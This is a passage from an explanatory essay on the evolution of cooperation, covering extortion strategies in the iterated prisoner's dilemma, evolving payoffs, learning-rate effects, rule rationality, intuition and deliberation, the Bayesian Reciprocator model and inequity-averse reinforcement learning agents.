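Reciprocity can also do badly against a single determined opponent. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies can be very simple. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and the game goes on indefinitely. One player cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates and never cooperates after the partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share x of rounds, this player cooperates in 5x/7 of them, and their payoffs per round are:

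extortioner: 3x − 5x/7 = 16x/7

partner: 3(5x/7) − x = 8x/7

The extortioner earns twice as much as the partner whatever the partner does. The partner earns more the more often it cooperates, so its best response is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.14 per round. The extortioner then earns 2.29, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat avoids being exploited by the extortioner in the long run, but both end up defecting and earning nothing. Generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness of two thirds limits the extortioner to 2 per round, but earns only 1 itself. A selfish learner fares little better. The extortioner's degree of reciprocity is 5/7, well above c/b, so the learner raises its own payoff by cooperating more until it cooperates every time.

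People can also learn to give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with extortionate or generous programs. When the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

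Extortion is not robust either, because two extortioners earn nothing from each other. García and van Veelen describe these strategies as catalysts of cooperation that are never a stable outcome of evolution. In the example, extortioners and defectors both earn nothing against always-defect, so extortioners can become common by chance. Once they are common, cooperators earn more than defectors.

### When the payoffs evolve

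The arguments so far assume fixed payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let payoffs evolve along with strategies. In their simulations, each member of a population of 100 had a memory-one strategy and its own values of b and c, which started at 3 and 1. While only strategies could change, cooperation became common. Then mutations began to change b by up to 0.1 at a time, and c changed with it so that b = 1.25c + 1.75.

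The table shows what this relation implies at three values of c. Its last two columns come from Stewart and Plotkin's conditions for a strategy to resist replacement by any mutant when selection is strong.

| c | b | b − c | b/c | Limit on forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat | Does win-stay, lose-shift resist replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% | yes |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 | 45% | no |
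| 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 33% | no |

Among cooperators, selection favours mutants with a higher benefit b and cost c of cooperation, because b − c is larger. But b/c falls, and Stewart and Plotkin proved that fewer cooperative strategies and more defecting ones can then resist replacement. Defection soon dominated the populations, and average payoffs often fell, even though mutual cooperation would have yielded a higher payoff than at the start.

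In another version, mutations could also let a lone cooperator recover part of the benefit it gave. Cooperation collapsed as before, and the remaining cooperators then gained from recovering more. This turned the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, and strategies that took turns came to dominate. A population fixed on steady cooperation at the start would have had the wrong rule by the end.

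The collapse also occurred when selection was weak, when payoffs mutated less often than strategies, and when a player's mutation set the partner's costs instead of its own. But it depends on the assumed relation between benefit and cost. Cooperation survived when the benefit b could grow without raising the cost c, and it increased when costs grew faster than benefits. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019), however, models games that change in response to the players' past actions, and finds that such changes can greatly reduce the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation.

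### Why slow learners matter

In all these models, strategies spread by selection or imitation. The outcome also varies when selfish learners use gradient ascent instead. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners ended at always-defect when they all learned at the same speed and near generous tit-for-tat when their speeds differed widely. The payoff gradient helps explain this difference.

Take a learner with cooperation probabilities p and q, whose partner has degree of reciprocity r and cooperates in a share y of rounds. The gradient gives the effect of a small increase in p or q on the learner's payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas can be rearranged as:

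effect of raising p: (br − c) × y / D

effect of raising q: (br − c) × (1 − y) / D

D, which is 1 minus the product of the two players' degrees of reciprocity, is always positive here, so both effects have the same sign as br − c. The learner therefore gains by raising both probabilities when r is above the threshold c/b, and by lowering both when r is below it. The factors y and 1 − y appear because p matters only after the partner has cooperated and q only after the partner has defected.

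In the simulations of 2,500 learners, c was half of b, so cooperating was worthwhile only against partners with r above one half. The learners started with random strategies, and no probability could go below 0.001 or above 0.999. At each step, every learner played all the others and then adjusted its strategy by an amount that depended on its learning rate. In one simulation every learner had a rate of 0.2, and in another the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

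Both populations began by moving towards defection. Random strategies have an average r of zero, so every learner could gain at first by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon lost much of both. As they began to defect, y fell towards zero, and so did the pressure on p, but the pressure on q remained. In a population of defectors only, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners had hardly moved by then, so those that had started with a high p lost their forgiveness but still returned cooperation.

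Eventually nobody forgave more than the minimum. The population with equal learning rates then had a higher average p than the other population, but its highest values of p, which mattered more, were lower. When two players both have r close to 1, D is close to zero, so raising p has a much greater effect. One chance act of cooperation between such players starts a long run of mutual cooperation, and a higher p makes the run longer. The most reciprocal players therefore had a strong incentive to become more so, and their example made cooperation beneficial for others. Once enough of the population reciprocated, forgiveness became beneficial too, and it rose towards one half, where r = c/b and a partner's payoff no longer depends on what the partner does.

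Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had learned at different rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after all its members were switched to the same, sufficiently low rate. Introducing different rates into the population that had learned at equal rates did not stop it from ending at always-defect. The variation mattered because it preserved some highly reciprocal strategies during the initial collapse.

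Variation in learning rates also helped populations recover. Wolfe and Plotkin took 250 learners at generous tit-for-tat and raised everyone's forgiveness by one millionth. A population with equal learning rates ended up defecting, while one with different rates returned to generous tit-for-tat. They also pushed a random part of the population away from generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with different rates and 500 with equal rates. Every learner returned to the highest p in all the simulations with different rates, but none did in any of those with equal rates.

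These results cover only learners that used reactive strategies, which leaves out most memory-one strategies, and that calculated their gradients against the entire population. Varied learning rates cannot help if no learner reciprocates strongly at the start or if b/c is too low. A little random noise in the learning also brought a population with equal learning rates close to generous tit-for-tat, but it did not keep an isolated pair of learners from mutual defection.

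### How far larger populations answer the objection

Supporters of the first view can reply that cooperation can be common without lasting forever. In Nowak's simulations, larger populations and more mutation lengthened the cooperative phases until they took up nearly all of the time. This is consistent with the theorem that every equilibrium has a way out, because the theorem does not cover how long a population will take to find it.

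The reply is good, but it means reciprocity's success depends on population size, mutation and learning rates as much as on the strategy itself. García and van Veelen argue that the way new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than the strategies' sophistication does. Nowak's mutants tended to have probabilities near 0 or 1, which helped cooperation. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports less cooperation in familiar models under other reasonable assumptions about mutation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that changing the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced, or how much they remembered could switch the outcome of evolution between cooperation and defection.

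A larger population does not always favour cooperation, either. When Wolfe and Plotkin varied b/c and the spread of learning rates, groups of 10 learners often reached different outcomes under the same conditions. Groups of 1,000 almost always reached generous tit-for-tat if b/c and the spread were high enough, and always-defect otherwise.

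## The view that one rule pays when games cannot be told apart

The models so far mostly put players in a single game whose payoffs and length they could, in principle, take into account. In real life, people often don't know which game they are in. Two strangers who share a taxi may never meet again, or may turn out to be colleagues. Some economists and psychologists therefore argue that selection and learning act on rules that each cover a class of situations.

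### Rules and acts

The economist Robert Aumann set out the underlying distinction in *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008). An act-rational agent chooses the best action in every situation. A rule-rational agent adopts the rule that does best on average across many similar situations, and follows it even in the occasional situation where another action would do better. In a later lecture, *Rule Rationality* (2017), Aumann offered the idea as a synthesis of two schools of economics. He began with the 2002 Nobel prize, which by his account Daniel Kahneman shared for showing that people are irrational and Vernon Smith for showing that they are rational. Both can be right if people follow rules that usually serve them well.

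In one example, a population of tit-for-tat players plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A share s of encounters lasts ten rounds, the rest last one, and players cannot tell which kind they are in. A tit-for-tat player earns 20 points in a long encounter and 2 in a short one, for an average of 20s + 2(1 − s). A player who always defects earns 3 in either. Tit-for-tat players therefore earn more when s exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent.

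The threshold is this low because defecting in a long encounter loses 17 points, while cooperating in a short one loses only 1. If half of all encounters are long, tit-for-tat averages 11 points and always-defect averages 3. A player who knew each encounter's length in advance and chose the better of the two strategies would average 11.5, only half a point more than tit-for-tat.

### Choosing not to tell games apart

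An agent may also gain by treating games as the same when it could tell them apart. In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2015) model players who first decide which games to group together. A game is then drawn at random, and each player acts knowing how the other has grouped the games.

In the first example, two players play one of two games, each equally likely. In both, two cooperators get 9 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A lone defector gets 9.5 in one game, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma, and 8.5 in the other, which makes it a stag hunt. Players who treat the games separately defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so they average at most 5. Players who treat them as one game can cooperate in both and earn 9. A player who defected in both while the partner cooperated would also average 9, and so gain nothing. A player who separated the games would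 do worse, because the partner would see this and defect in both.

This equilibrium depends on players seeing each other's groupings. A player who could separate the games in secret would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperate in the stag hunt and average 9.25. Heller and Winter find that if players cannot observe groupings at all, only act-rational equilibria remain. The advantage of tit-for-tat in the 1/18 example does not depend on seeing groupings, because it comes from the player's own inability to tell the games apart.

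### Generosity towards strangers

People often cooperate in anonymous, one-round experiments even though they gain nothing by it. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, compare this to a traveller tipping at a restaurant abroad that they will never visit again. Many researchers have attributed such generosity to competition between groups or to concern for others. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tried to explain it by the fact that people lose more when they mistake a repeated interaction for a one-time one than when they make the opposite mistake.

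They simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In each generation, agents paired off at random for a donation game that lasted either one round or an uncertain number of rounds. Each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, and then played either tit-for-tat or always-defect. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring.

In one set of simulations, every agent used the cue and the true frequency of one-shot games to judge which kind of game was more likely. Only how often agents cooperated after each judgement could evolve. The first generation almost never cooperated in games it judged to be one-shot. In the main example, b was three times c, half of the games were one-shot, and an agent that judged a game to be one-shot had a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. Agents evolved to cooperate in games they judged to be one-shot 87 per cent of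 the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96 per cent when they averaged ten. When a clearer cue cut the chance of being wrong to 7 per cent and repeated games averaged ten rounds, agents still evolved to cooperate 47 per cent of the time.

The earlier calculation roughly accounts for these numbers. The threshold is 5.6 per cent for ten-round games and 12.5 per cent for five-round games. A 16 per cent chance of a repeated game exceeds both thresholds by enough for cooperation to spread. A 7 per cent chance is only slightly above the lower one, so cooperating brings little advantage.

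In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their judgement of whether a game was one-shot or repeated, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed to judge it repeated. They evolved to need very little. With the same payoffs and the less clear cue, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-shot games and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

Delton and colleagues repeated both sets for 750 combinations of parameters. The benefit ranged from 1.5 to 10 times the cost, repeated games averaged between 2 and 100 rounds, and between 10 and 90 per cent of games were one-shot. The clarity of the cue explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the results. This is less surprising when games are long. If the benefit is three times the cost and repeated games last 100 rounds, cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting whenever the chance of a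 repeated game is above one in 198, and even a good cue that a game is one-shot will often leave a chance that high. Generosity failed to evolve mainly where repeated games were so short, or benefits so small, that reciprocity couldn't evolve either.

Delton and colleagues describe their agents as cooperating "irrationally", but Zimmermann and Efferson argue that unbiased rational agents would behave the same way. The threshold calculation supports this argument, because an agent that believes a game is probably one-shot can still expect to earn more by cooperating. Similarly, a person who thinks a fire is unlikely can sensibly buy insurance. The simulations therefore explain generosity without giving the agents any bias or any concern for their partners.

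### Defecting once and then cooperating

Zimmermann and Efferson also object that the agents cannot adapt when they learn more about how long a game will last. An agent that expected a single round would discover its mistake as soon as a second round began, but in this model an agent that defects in the first round must defect in every later one.

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran the simulations with more flexible strategies. In one version, he replaced always-defect with a repentant strategy that defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. The table shows this strategy in the ten-round example and adds partners who play tit-for-two-tats. In every row, a player who cooperates from the start earns 2 in a short encounter and 20 in a long one.

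| Partners play | Alternative to cooperating from the start | Payoff in one round | Payoff in ten rounds | Cooperating from the start pays if the share of long encounters exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | always defect | 3 | 3 | 1/18 |
| Tit-for-tat | defect once, then cooperate | 3 | 18 | 1/3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | defect once, then cooperate | 3 | 21 | never pays |

A tit-for-tat partner punishes the opening defection once, in round 2, and then returns to cooperation. The defector loses only 2 points in a long encounter instead of 17, so cooperating first is better only if long encounters are six times as common. The threshold for the share of long encounters is now c/b. Against tit-for-two-tats, which ignores a single defection, defecting first is better even when the encounter is certain to be long.

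Zefferman's most damaging version combined forgiveness with a warier form of repentance. It replaced always-defect with a strategy that defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and then keeps cooperating until its partner defects. In the initial population, 5 per cent of agents used tit-for-two-tats in place of tit-for-tat. Cooperation in one-shot games almost disappeared for most of the 750 parameter combinations. Agents evolved to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that a game was repeated.

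He also analysed the case where agents have no cue, which should favour generosity most. Without the cue, there are 250 combinations of benefit, game length and frequency of one-shot games. Cooperating in the first round was stable against the simple repentant strategy in 160 of them. It was stable in none when the wary strategy and tit-for-two-tats were both present.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, replied that their model predicts these results. If defection is the best opening in a long game, a player loses nothing by mistaking a long game for a short one. They wrote that they had assumed reciprocity evolves and had asked only what uncertainty adds to it.

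This is a good defence of the argument about unequal mistakes, but it weakens that argument more than it first appears to. Two players who both use the wary strategy defect in the first round and cooperate in the other nine, so they earn 18 of a possible 20 points each. A population of such players reciprocates a great deal but is never generous in one-shot games. Yet Krasnow and Delton later repeated the claim that when cooperation is advantageous in repeated games, it is also advantageous in games that are probably one-shot. That is true only if defecting in the first round loses a player many points, which depends on how forgiving the partners are.

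Zefferman argues instead that people come to new encounters prepared to learn the local custom, and calls this a norm psychology. Repeated games have so many equilibria that separate groups will settle on different ways of playing, so a newcomer does better by learning the group's custom than by always cooperating first. Zefferman also points out that cooperation in economic experiments varies widely between societies.

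In all of these models, a player can only cooperate fully or not at all. According to *Super-additive cooperation*, repeated interaction alone doesn't reliably support cooperation when players can choose how much to give.

### When finding out takes effort

In Delton and colleagues' simulations, agents receive their cue without losing any payoff. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, let agents find out which game they were in, but reduced their payoff for doing so. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends this model.

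The agents play two kinds of game. One is a one-shot donation game. The other, which makes up a share s of encounters, represents interactions with later consequences, such as repetition or damage to a reputation. In this second kind, two cooperators earn b − c each, and any other pair of moves earns both players nothing. An agent can act on intuition, which doesn't reduce its payoff but gives the same response in both games, or deliberate, which identifies the game correctly. Deliberating lowers the agent's payoff by an amount that varies at random between encounters, and each agent has a limit on how large a reduction it will accept.

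Selection can lead to one of two strategies. An agent may always defect without deliberating, or it may cooperate by default and deliberate when doing so reduces its payoff little enough, defecting if the game turns out to be one-shot. Deliberation saves the cooperative agent c in each one-shot game and gains it nothing in a lasting game. It is therefore worth c(1 − s), which is the most payoff the agent will give up to deliberate.

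The cooperative strategy is an equilibrium when s exceeds c/b, the same threshold as for the simple repentant strategy. With b = 4, c = 1 and deliberation costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection favours it once s reaches about 0.3. At that point agents deliberate in 70 per cent of encounters, so they cooperate in 30 per cent of one-shot games. When s is 0.9, deliberation is rarely worth its cost, so they cooperate in 90 per cent of one-shot games.

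In this model, deliberation can only reduce cooperation. Selection never favours agents who have an impulse to defect and overcome it by thinking. Jagau and van Veelen examine the result in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017). A short calculation shows how much this result can depend on the costs of deliberation.

Suppose agents defect by default and deliberate only to find lasting games in which to cooperate. Their cooperation earns nothing unless the partner has also deliberated. If partners deliberate in a share x of encounters, deliberating is worth 3sx when b = 4 and c = 1. If the cost of deliberating is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent will deliberate in a share 3sx of its encounters. This share is less than x when s is below one third, so deliberation dies out. When s is higher than one third, deliberation becomes more common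 until agents do better by cooperating by default.

Now suppose that s is 0.2 and that deliberating lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 in half of encounters and by 2 in the other half. If everyone deliberates only in the first half, the gain from deliberating is 0.3, which exceeds the loss of 0.1 but not the loss of 2. Cooperating by default doesn't improve a player's payoff, because lasting games are too rare. This population is stable, and its members cooperate only after deliberating.

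Bear and colleagues' extensions relax the assumption that intuition is blind and deliberation is perfect. When deliberation is right only 90 per cent of the time and lasting games are common, agents stop deliberating and cooperate in every game. Deliberating might lead them to defect by mistake in a lasting game, and they would lose more from that mistake than they would gain by deliberating.

Intuition can also pick up some information about the game. Suppose an agent's hunch about whether a game is one-shot or lasting is right three times out of four. Bear and colleagues find that selection then favours following the hunch when lasting games are less common, and ignoring it when they are common enough. With b = 4 and c = 1, selection switches between the two when half of all games are lasting. At that point, a game that seems one-shot has a one-in-four chance of being lasting. Cooperating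 gains 3 points if it is lasting and loses 1 otherwise, so the average gain is zero. If lasting games are any more common, an agent does better to cooperate whatever its hunch, provided its partners cooperate in lasting games.

This result strengthens the case for a single rule, because it now holds even when agents have some ability to tell their games apart, as long as their information is too poor to change which behavior benefits them most.

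### Whether people cooperate by intuition

Rand and others have applied this reasoning to people in the social heuristics hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, people get used to cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and they then cooperate by intuition in experiments where it doesn't. Hurrying or distracting them should therefore increase cooperation in one-shot dilemmas. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* recounts that Rand, Greene and Nowak found this pattern in a series of studies.

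*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters pushed participants towards intuition or deliberation, for example by limiting their time. Intuition increased cooperation where selfishness was always the best choice. It had no effect where cooperating could benefit the participant, which fits the hypothesis because deliberation gives people no reason to defect there.

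*The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* notes that some replications found no evidence of intuitive cooperation. Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that intuition reflects each person's experience, so people who usually do better by defecting should defect by intuition. This extension is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless researchers measure that experience separately.

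*Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports experiments in which extreme time pressure and mental fatigue made people more selfish. It suggests that people need a moment's thought to recognise that a new situation resembles a familiar one. If so, cooperation would be highest at a moderate level of deliberation. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that improved tests support the hypothesis that intuition favours cooperation. Overall, the evidence for intuitive cooperation is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on how experimenters limit deliberation and whom they test.

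People's generosity also responds to cues about the situation. Delton and colleagues point out that promising participants anonymity often fails to make them more selfish, while a procedure that visibly guarantees it does reduce their giving. This could be because people doubt what experimenters tell them or because their habits respond more to the setting than to instructions, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

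### Carrying habits between recognisably different games

An agent with limited cognition may reuse a rule even when it knows that two games differ. In 2007 the political scientist Jenna Bednar and the social scientist Scott Page modelled agents that play several games and need more effort to use complex strategies. These agents can save effort by using the same routine in more than one game, so how they play one game depends on which others they play.

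Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel tested for this kind of carry-over in people, in an experiment that Heller and Winter describe. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a game drawn at random from a small set. Unless the set was very simple, what they learned in one game affected how they played the others. Some seemed to group several games together and choose the best response to the average game in the group. The groupings also depended on the names of the actions, which did not affect the payoffs.

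## The view that concern for cooperative partners is what carries over

A player using tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. This works if both players have the same two moves in every round and the moves keep their meaning. But if a partner shared food yesterday and today's choice is between three ways of dividing up work, there is no move to copy. Some cognitive scientists therefore argue that people carry a concern for their partners' payoffs from game to game, rather than a rule about moves. An agent that counts a partner's payoff as well as its own can rank the options in any game, even one it has never played.

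### Copying moves when the payoffs change

Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, simulated agents that played a new two-player game each round, choosing between options A and B. Tit-for-tat agents copied the letter their partner had last chosen. The other agents valued their own payoff plus λ times their partner's, with λ equal to 0 (selfish), 1 (altruistic) or −1 (spiteful). Some of these agents assumed that partners chose at random, while others used a partner's past choices to infer its λ and predict its next choice.

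When every game was a prisoner's dilemma and A was always the cooperative move, tit-for-tat took over the population. When other symmetric games were included, it declined quickly, and even the altruists did better. When the games had no restrictions, copying the partner's last letter earned no more than choosing at random.

Part of this failure comes from the labels. A player could return help with help, whichever letter labels the helpful option, but it would have to measure help by looking at payoffs, which the agents with a λ already do.

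The simulations are weaker evidence for concern itself, because the agents that won in the two wider sets of games were selfish. None of the agents could care more about some partners than others, so the altruists helped spiteful partners as readily as they helped each other.

### Concern that depends on belief

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that can. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values each partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner has the same utility as itself:

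utility = own payoff + the sum, over all partners, of (belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator × the partner's payoff)

In the donation game, giving changes this utility by bB − c, where B is the probability the agent assigns to its partner being of its own kind. The agent therefore gives when B exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, it gives when B is more than one-third. As it becomes surer of a partner, it will accept a higher cost for the same benefit.

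In each round, the agent chooses the action that maximizes this utility for that round. It doesn't consider how the partner will respond or how many rounds remain, so it will cooperate in a final round with a partner it trusts. It stops cooperating with defectors only because its beliefs about them change.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the Bayesian Reciprocator with two simpler types. A Selfish player values only its own payoff, and an Altruistic player values everyone's payoff as much as its own. No player can see another's utility, so the Bayesian Reciprocator uses theory of mind to infer it from behaviour, updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Its new belief in each type is proportional to its old belief multiplied by the probability that this type would have acted as the partner did. If players make mistakes with probability ε, a type takes its best action with probability 1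 − ε and each other action with a share of ε. Before the first round, the agent assigns a probability of one half to its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types in the simulation.

### One update in the give-or-keep game

In the give-or-keep game, one player either gives up 1 so that the other gets 3, or keeps it. Suppose Alice decides first and Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, decides next. One choice in 40 is a mistake.

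If Alice is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, she starts with a belief of one half that Bob is like her. Giving is then worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 to her, so she will intend to give. An Altruistic Alice will too, and only a Selfish Alice will intend to keep. If Alice keeps, Bob therefore calculates:

Bayesian Reciprocator: 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125

Altruistic: 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.00625

Selfish: 0.25 × 0.975 = 0.24375

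Dividing each number by their total gives probabilities of about 5, 2 and 93 per cent. Bob now thinks the probability that Alice is like him is far below one third, so he keeps. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| What has happened | Bayesian Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish | Bob's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% | give |
| Alice gives | 66% | 33% | 1% | give |
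| Alice keeps | 5% | 2% | 93% | keep |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 66% | 1% | 33% | give |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 5% | 93% | 2% | keep |

Alice's decision to keep counts in her favour if Bob kept first, because a Bayesian Reciprocator in her place would suspect Bob of being Selfish and keep as well.

This helps the two players recover from mistakes. Suppose Bob keeps by accident. Alice keeps in return, but Bob can see why and gives at his next turn. His gift brings Alice's belief in him back to one half, which is enough for her to give again, whereas two tit-for-tat players would go on retaliating.

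Later mistakes do less damage. If Alice has already given once, a single unexplained refusal lowers Bob's belief only to one half, and he keeps giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance of first impressions. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, forgives with the same probability no matter how long the partner has cooperated.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To interpret Alice's choice, Bob has to know what she believes about him. Her beliefs depend on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Modellers often stop after a fixed number of levels, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that the number of models still grows exponentially and the resulting beliefs can be unstable.

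As a shortcut, Bob instead assumes that Alice believes what an outsider would believe after seeing exactly the events that he and Alice have both seen. Under this assumption, which the table above relies on, players who have seen the same events need only one shared set of beliefs. One set is enough for the whole population if every interaction is public, but a population of N players may need as many as 2^N sets if some interactions are public and others private.

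The shortcut goes wrong when players see the same event differently. If Alice mistakes Bob's gift for a refusal, she will stop giving. Bob doesn't know about her mistake, so he will think she is being selfish.

### Games that never repeat

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their agent in the Game Generator, a program that creates a new decision each time. One player decides, and one or two others may benefit. The program draws a random number of costs and benefits and turns them into options. Each option lets the decider give up c so that another player gains c plus an extra amount, and the decider can always do nothing. In the main simulations, c averaged 1 and the extra amount averaged 5. The options had no names and came in random order, so tit-for-tat had no action labeled "cooperate" to copy.

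The payoffs vary much more here than in a repeated donation game, but the basic problem is the same. One player decides whether to help another at a cost smaller than the benefit, and with these settings about 37 per cent of the costs are zero. Players don't have to guess what someone else is choosing at the same moment, as in the stag hunt, or learn to take turns, as in some snowdrift games.

Each evolving population had ten members, who were Selfish, Altruistic or Bayesian Reciprocators. Players copied the types of those with high payoffs, and occasionally switched type at random. With a mistake probability of 0.025, Selfish players were the most common when each pair met for fewer than three decisions, and Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common when pairs met for three or more. Bayesian Reciprocators lose a little to each Selfish player before they recognise it, and need enough later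 exchanges with each other to make up for the loss.

Mistakes make it harder to recognise a partner's type, so cooperation needs longer games when mistakes are common. With nine decisions per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators still outcompeted Selfish players as long as the error rate was below 0.3.

In another set of simulations, no pair met more than once, but other players could sometimes watch. The agent, unchanged, became the most common type once enough of the interactions were public. Watching others also helped it tell Altruistic players from its own kind, because Altruistic players went on helping those whom everyone knew to be Selfish. When enough interactions were public, cooperation survived error rates above 0.2 in players' actions. It was much more sensitive to errors in their observations, because the agent's shortcut assumes that everyone has seen the same thing. Even when every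 interaction was public, Selfish players won once the rate of observation errors reached 0.075.

### Against the classic strategies

Tit-for-tat and similar strategies cannot play in the Game Generator, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested their agent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It competed against always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, an extortioner, and Forgiver, a strategy that punishes exploitation once and then offers to cooperate again. The populations had 100 members, and new types appeared so rarely that usually only one type was present at a time.

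Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay, lose-shift when players moved at the same time and Forgiver when they took turns. But always-defect won at all but the lowest error rates and highest values of b/c. Once included, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common strategy in both versions of the game for nearly every combination of settings. The classic strategies did not sustain cooperation at error rates above 0.1, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate. Always-defect still won in the shortest games with the lowest b/c. The results were similar when the rivals were all the memory-one strategies that never randomise.

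This is good evidence that one utility can replace several specialised strategies. But the comparison favours the Bayesian Reciprocator because its starting beliefs cover every type in the tournament. It only has to work out which type it is facing, while tit-for-tat begins with no information about its rivals. A rival not covered by those beliefs would be a harder test, such as one that cooperates when little is at stake and defects when the gain is large. The theorem on indirect invasion that García and van Veelen report also leaves no reason to expect the Bayesian Reciprocator to win permanently.

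### How much the designers built in

The simulations show that a population can keep this kind of concern once some members have it, but not that a learner would acquire it. The agent learns who its partners are, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote its concern for them into the utility, and evolution then selected from a short list of types.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do compare their utility with another non-selfish one. An agent that tries to keep its total payoff equal to its partners' lost to the Bayesian Reciprocator in the Game Generator. Their work also improves on earlier models of whether selection favours non-selfish utilities. Those models assumed that players could see each other's utilities or that similar players met more often than by chance, whereas players here can rely only on each other's behaviour.

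The designers also chose the starting belief of one half. It makes the agent open with a gift in the give-or-keep game, so the agent starts out with the niceness that Axelrod recommended. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their results hold for other starting beliefs. The threshold c/b helps explain why. With b = 3 and c = 1, any starting belief above one third leads to the same first move.

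The starting belief matters more when b is less than twice c, because a belief of one half is then too low to prompt an opening gift. Cooperation can still begin, even after a player keeps. With b = 1.6 and c = 1, Alice keeps, which all but rules out that she is Altruistic and raises Bob's belief that she is like him to 66 per cent, just enough for him to give.

A more serious limitation is that the agent values the payoffs only of its own kind, which is why Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". In the last row of the table, Alice gives to Bob just after he kept, so Bob concludes that she is Altruistic and stops valuing her payoff. A Bayesian Reciprocator therefore gives less to a player who helps everyone than to one who retaliates.

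Bayesian Reciprocators probably survive better because they exploit unconditional cooperators once they recognise them, as win-stay, lose-shift does. This should limit the drift toward unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat populations. But it also means that their concern extends only to partners who share their own condition for cooperating, not to everyone who cooperates.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues answer part of this objection by saying that two agents need to match only in how they value others' welfare, so their tastes in food or work can differ. The types in the simulations are very distinct, but real partners may value others a little less than the agent does, or only in some situations. The agent would then need a rule for deciding when a partner is similar enough.

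### Fixed concern in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had already been adding concern for others to their agents' rewards. In most of this work, the designer sets how strong the concern is, and the agent learns how to act on it in games where cooperation takes many steps.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, each agent lost reward when its recent earnings differed from those of others. With N agents, agent i received:

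own reward − α/(N − 1) × (total amount by which others are ahead of i) − β/(N − 1) × (total amount by which i is ahead of others)

The α term is a simple model of envy and the β term a simple model of guilt. In Cleanup, groups of five agents, all with the guilt term, cooperated, and two of them regularly cleared the waste. Envy did not help. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, guilt helped only slightly. A single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, but the group lost much of the gain to fines.

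Guilt also worked partly as early feedback. Selfish agents have trouble learning that taking apples now leads to a shortage much later, whereas guilt follows immediately. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. Agents that felt guilt were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to feel it for cooperation to last.

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a target division of reward, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent's target is to keep everything for itself, at 45° it is to earn as much as the average of the others, and at 90° it is for everything to go to the others. Agents lose reward in proportion to the gap between the target angle and the actual one. The table gives the group's total reward and an equality score from 0 to 1 in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch,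 a version of Harvest.

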